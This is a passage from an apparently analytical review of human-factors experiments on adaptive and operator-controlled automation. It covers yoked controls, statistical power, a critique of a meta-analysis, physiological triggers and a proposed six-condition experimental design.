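The rule that triggers changes in automation can affect people's opinions even when the system starts every change. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, Crystal Miller (2013) compared two versions of an adaptive system for supervising simulated drones. Both adjusted the automation to the operator's performance, but one gave more weight to high-priority tasks and the other treated all tasks equally. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but the weighted version surprised people significantly less. Someone who had compared only the unweighted version with automation that operators control with a button might have blamed the surprises on adaptive automation in general.

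### What matched schedules can show

Yoked controls help separate the value of good timing from the value of having automation at all. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) used them with 36 students, who did the steering task from the MATB while counting occasional high tones among low ones. For 12 students, brain activity determined when the computer took over the steering. Another 12 had exactly the same schedule as a partner in the first group, and the last 12 had a similar number of changes at random times.

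| Measure | Brain-driven | Yoked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The brain-driven group did significantly better on both measures. Frequent breaks from steering can't explain this, because all three groups had them. The result is better evidence for the brain signal than the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which the brain-driven group did not differ significantly from its yoked partners.

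The averages also understate the effect, because they combine two 16-minute trials. The system was set to keep engagement steady in one trial and to do the opposite in the other. The reported statistics imply that the brain-driven group rated its workload at about 44 in the first trial and 84 in the second, while the other groups stayed in the high 80s. A reduction of more than 40 points from timing alone would be extraordinary. Bailey and colleagues found a difference of less than five points with a similar system and a busier set of tasks, so the larger figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

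Yoking can also hide some of the benefit of good timing. If the experimenter's script makes everyone busy at the same times, a yoked partner will receive some of the help when it is needed. The comparison then measures the benefit of timing help to the individual, but not the full benefit of timing it to the task.

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared performance-based changes in automation with time-based ones in a 24-person drone experiment and found no significant difference in performance. This is consistent with their suspicion that performance-based automation had helped in earlier experiments only because a change in the automation made people pay attention.

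However, the performance-based group had significantly more changes, and the number of changes can itself affect performance and workload. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Hadley and colleagues had nine people steer while the automation cycled every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People steered most accurately with the 15-second cycle but rated their workload highest. The extra changes in the drone experiment could therefore have helped people or burdened them, and either could have obscured the effect of timing.

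### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. It depends on the size of the difference compared with the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

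detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 18 people per group, the formula gives 0.93. The exact figure is 0.96, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from a small sample.

If each person tries both systems, the formula is 2.8 ÷ √*n*, and the result is in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores. These are the exact figures for three of the designs.

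| Design | Example | Difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people per group | Bailey and colleagues | 0.96 | 31% |
| 12 people per group | Ruff and colleagues | 1.20 | 22% |
| 24 people who each try both | Vogl and colleagues | 0.60 | 65% |

A difference of 0.96 standard deviations is large. The average person in the better group does better than about 83% of the other group. An experiment with 18 people per group would miss a difference half that size more often than not.

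The brain-driven group in Bailey's experiment rated its workload 4.7 points lower than its yoked partners rated theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16 points lower to 7 points higher. Good timing could therefore have reduced workload by the full 14.9 points that separated the brain-driven group from the button group, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the brain signal had no effect on workload.

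Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. With 18 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.68 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least a third. The 14.9-point gap, which is about one standard deviation, may therefore be real but smaller than it appears.

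To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then rule out anything larger. If they chose half a standard deviation, they would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling it out, even if the systems were exactly equal. None of the direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation from 2006 and 2012 had groups close to that size.

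### Does combining the studies help?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can detect differences that the individual experiments are too small to find. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, reported that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, safety by 0.30, workload by 0.50 and trust by 0.40. These figures don't show whether adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation, because Johnson counted both as "adaptive" and compared them with static automation or manual control.

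Johnson recorded who had authority over the changes in each study but did not report separate averages for adaptive and adaptable automation. An average improvement of 0.35 could mean that both kinds help equally. If half the studies tested each kind, it could also mean that adaptive automation improves performance by 0.60 and adaptable automation by 0.10, or the reverse.

Johnson's figures are also open to doubt. Johnson promised to report how much the results varied between the 35 studies but did not, and did not list the studies. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all have exactly the same width, even though the amount of evidence for each probably differed. Johnson also concluded that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and those based on performance worked worst, but gave no numbers to support this.

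Johnson's reference list gives Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper the title of their earlier one, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, and names the wrong co-authors for Sauer's 2012 experiment. It also omits two studies that Johnson cites for their findings on workload, one by Park and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. Johnson cites Sauer's experiment as an example of adaptive and non-adaptive automation performing similarly, but the experiment had no non-adaptive condition.

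These mistakes don't prove the averages wrong, but nobody can check the averages without a list of studies. The meta-analysis is at best weak evidence that changing the division of work is better than keeping it fixed.

Even if the effect size of 0.35 is accurate, a single experiment would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If both kinds of automation help, the difference between them is probably even smaller.

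### Many measures, few people

Researchers who test many outcomes will find some significant differences by chance. Bailey and colleagues used five main measures in each experiment and analysed how each varied with the system, the trial, the reliability of the gauges and people's complacency, separately and in combination. This gives 67 possible effects per experiment. If none of them were real, about three would still be significant on average.

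The result suggesting that the brain-driven system helped complacent people was one of those 67, and by itself it would arise by chance about 15 times in a thousand. The difference in workload between the brain signal and the button is more convincing, because the researchers had predicted it and it would remain significant after a correction for testing five measures. In the Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues reduced the risk of chance findings by combining related measures and correcting their follow-up tests for the number of comparisons.

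Splitting people at the median questionnaire score, as Bailey and colleagues did to identify complacent people, also wastes information. Two people with almost the same score can fall into different groups, while someone just above the median is treated like someone at the top of the scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the split makes a relationship with another measure harder to detect, about as much as losing a third of the participants would. The median also depends on who takes part, so half of an unusually vigilant group would still count as highly complacent.

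Short sessions can make it hard to tell the effect of a system from the effect of learning to use it. In the brain-signal experiment, people recalled 50% of the display readings after the first trial, 66% after the second and 77% after the third. This improvement was much larger than the difference between the brain-driven and button groups. People were still getting used to the tasks, and after the first trial they knew what kind of questions to expect.

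More practice could favor either kind of automation. Operators might learn when to ask for adaptable automation and find the decision easier, or they might learn to predict adaptive automation and find it less disruptive. A 45-minute experiment is too short to show which would happen faster.

Using students as participants probably matters more for some findings than for others. Students and pilots both have trouble watching a gauge while reading a message, so results about divided attention may apply to both. But a student who steers badly in an experiment doesn't endanger anyone or risk losing a licence. Students are therefore a poor guide to how willingly professionals would give control to the automation, or how carefully they would check its actions.

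### From a signal to a reason to act

Simulated triggers avoid the problem of interpreting signals from the body. The task model in the Army experiment, for example, let the researchers study handoffs without waiting for reliable sensors, but it may make adaptive automation look better than it would be in a cockpit.

Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, explains why better sensors wouldn't be enough. The paper is a conceptual argument, not a systematic review of the evidence. Before a system acts on a signal from the operator's body, its designers need evidence for several separate claims:

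- The sensors have detected a real change, and not just a head movement or a loose electrode.
- The change has a particular meaning, such as overload. The same signal may also reflect stress, fatigue, surprise or extra effort.
- Something is likely to go wrong soon. Vogl cites a flight simulator study in which signs of fatigue appeared although performance stayed fairly stable.
- The planned action would improve matters.

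The second claim isn't always necessary, because a system may be able to predict mistakes without identifying their psychological cause. The last claim is always necessary, and evidence for the others doesn't establish it. For example, a forecast that a pilot will drift off course holds only if conditions stay the same. It doesn't show whether having the computer take over the steering would prevent the error or distract the pilot further.

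In one of Vogl's invented examples, a pilot shows physical signs of strain during an approach to landing but flies accurately and answers the radio promptly. The system does nothing, because some strain is normal at that point. Later, the pilot's gaze narrows, the replies slow down and the aircraft begins to stray. The system now predicts an error within 30 seconds, but it only postpones a routine reminder. Even if the pilot then recovers, postponing the reminder may not be the reason, since the busy period may have ended.

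Most experiments with physiological triggers test all these claims together. If people do no better than their yoked partners, the sensor may be unreliable, engagement may be the wrong thing to measure, or taking over the steering may be the wrong response. A failure therefore doesn't show which part needs improvement. Nor does it show that people should start the changes themselves, because a better trigger or a milder response might have worked.

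The number of interventions does not show whether they help. Vogl cites a 2013 experiment by Lagu, Landry and Yoo in which heart-rate triggers caused more changes than performance triggers, but the benefits depended on the task. Vogl recommends comparing adaptive systems with static automation, with other policies, and with a system that detects a possible problem but deliberately does not intervene. Vogl's own framework for deciding when to act also needs testing, as Vogl acknowledges.

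### A better experiment

To find out why one arrangement works better than another, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time: who starts the change, when it happens, or whether the operator can refuse it. Clamann came close to isolating the right to refuse by using the same trigger for suggested and imposed changes.

The effect of who starts a change is harder to isolate, because people who can start a change also choose its timing. One solution would be to have operators first work through a scenario with a switch that turns the automation on and off. In a later session, the computer would repeat each operator's changes at the same points in an equivalent scenario. Operators would then get the timing they had chosen without having to decide when to switch.

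The full experiment could have six conditions, all with the same tasks and the same automation.

| Condition | Who starts the change | When it happens | Can the operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Operator | When the operator chooses | Not applicable |
| Replay | System | At the times the operator chose earlier | No |
| Triggered | System | When demand is high | No |
| Shuffled | System | At random times, with as many changes as in the triggered condition | No |
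| Consent | System | When demand is high | Yes, by not agreeing |
| Veto | System | When demand is high | Yes, by objecting in time |

Comparing free choice with replay would show the effect of having to start the changes. Replay would always come later, so the researchers would also need a group that used the switch both times, to measure how much people improve with practice. Comparing triggered with shuffled changes would show the value of good timing, if the researchers had first checked that the trigger detected high demand.

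An experiment could test the effect of a right to refuse by comparing triggered changes that take effect automatically with ones that operators must approve or can veto. Operators who refused changes would have less automation, or have it at different times, so a further group could receive only the changes that others had accepted, without being asked. Any difference between this group and the operators who could refuse would come from having and using that right, not from the amount or timing of the automation.

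The researchers could also have the system ignore half of its triggers at random, then compare how operators did in the minute after it acted with how they did in the minute after it did nothing. With 45 people and 20 triggers each, this would give 900 decisions to compare. The decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because each person would contribute 20, but the comparison would directly test whether acting at those moments helped.

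Forty-five people who each tried all six conditions would be roughly enough to detect differences of half a standard deviation in three planned comparisons. The participants would need to practice until their scores stopped improving, and the researchers would need to choose the main outcome in advance.

Even this experiment would be too small to measure rare accidents. If 45 people completed six sessions each without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 90 sessions. That rate would be far too dangerous for an airliner, so designers would also need to study incident reports and simulate rare failures.
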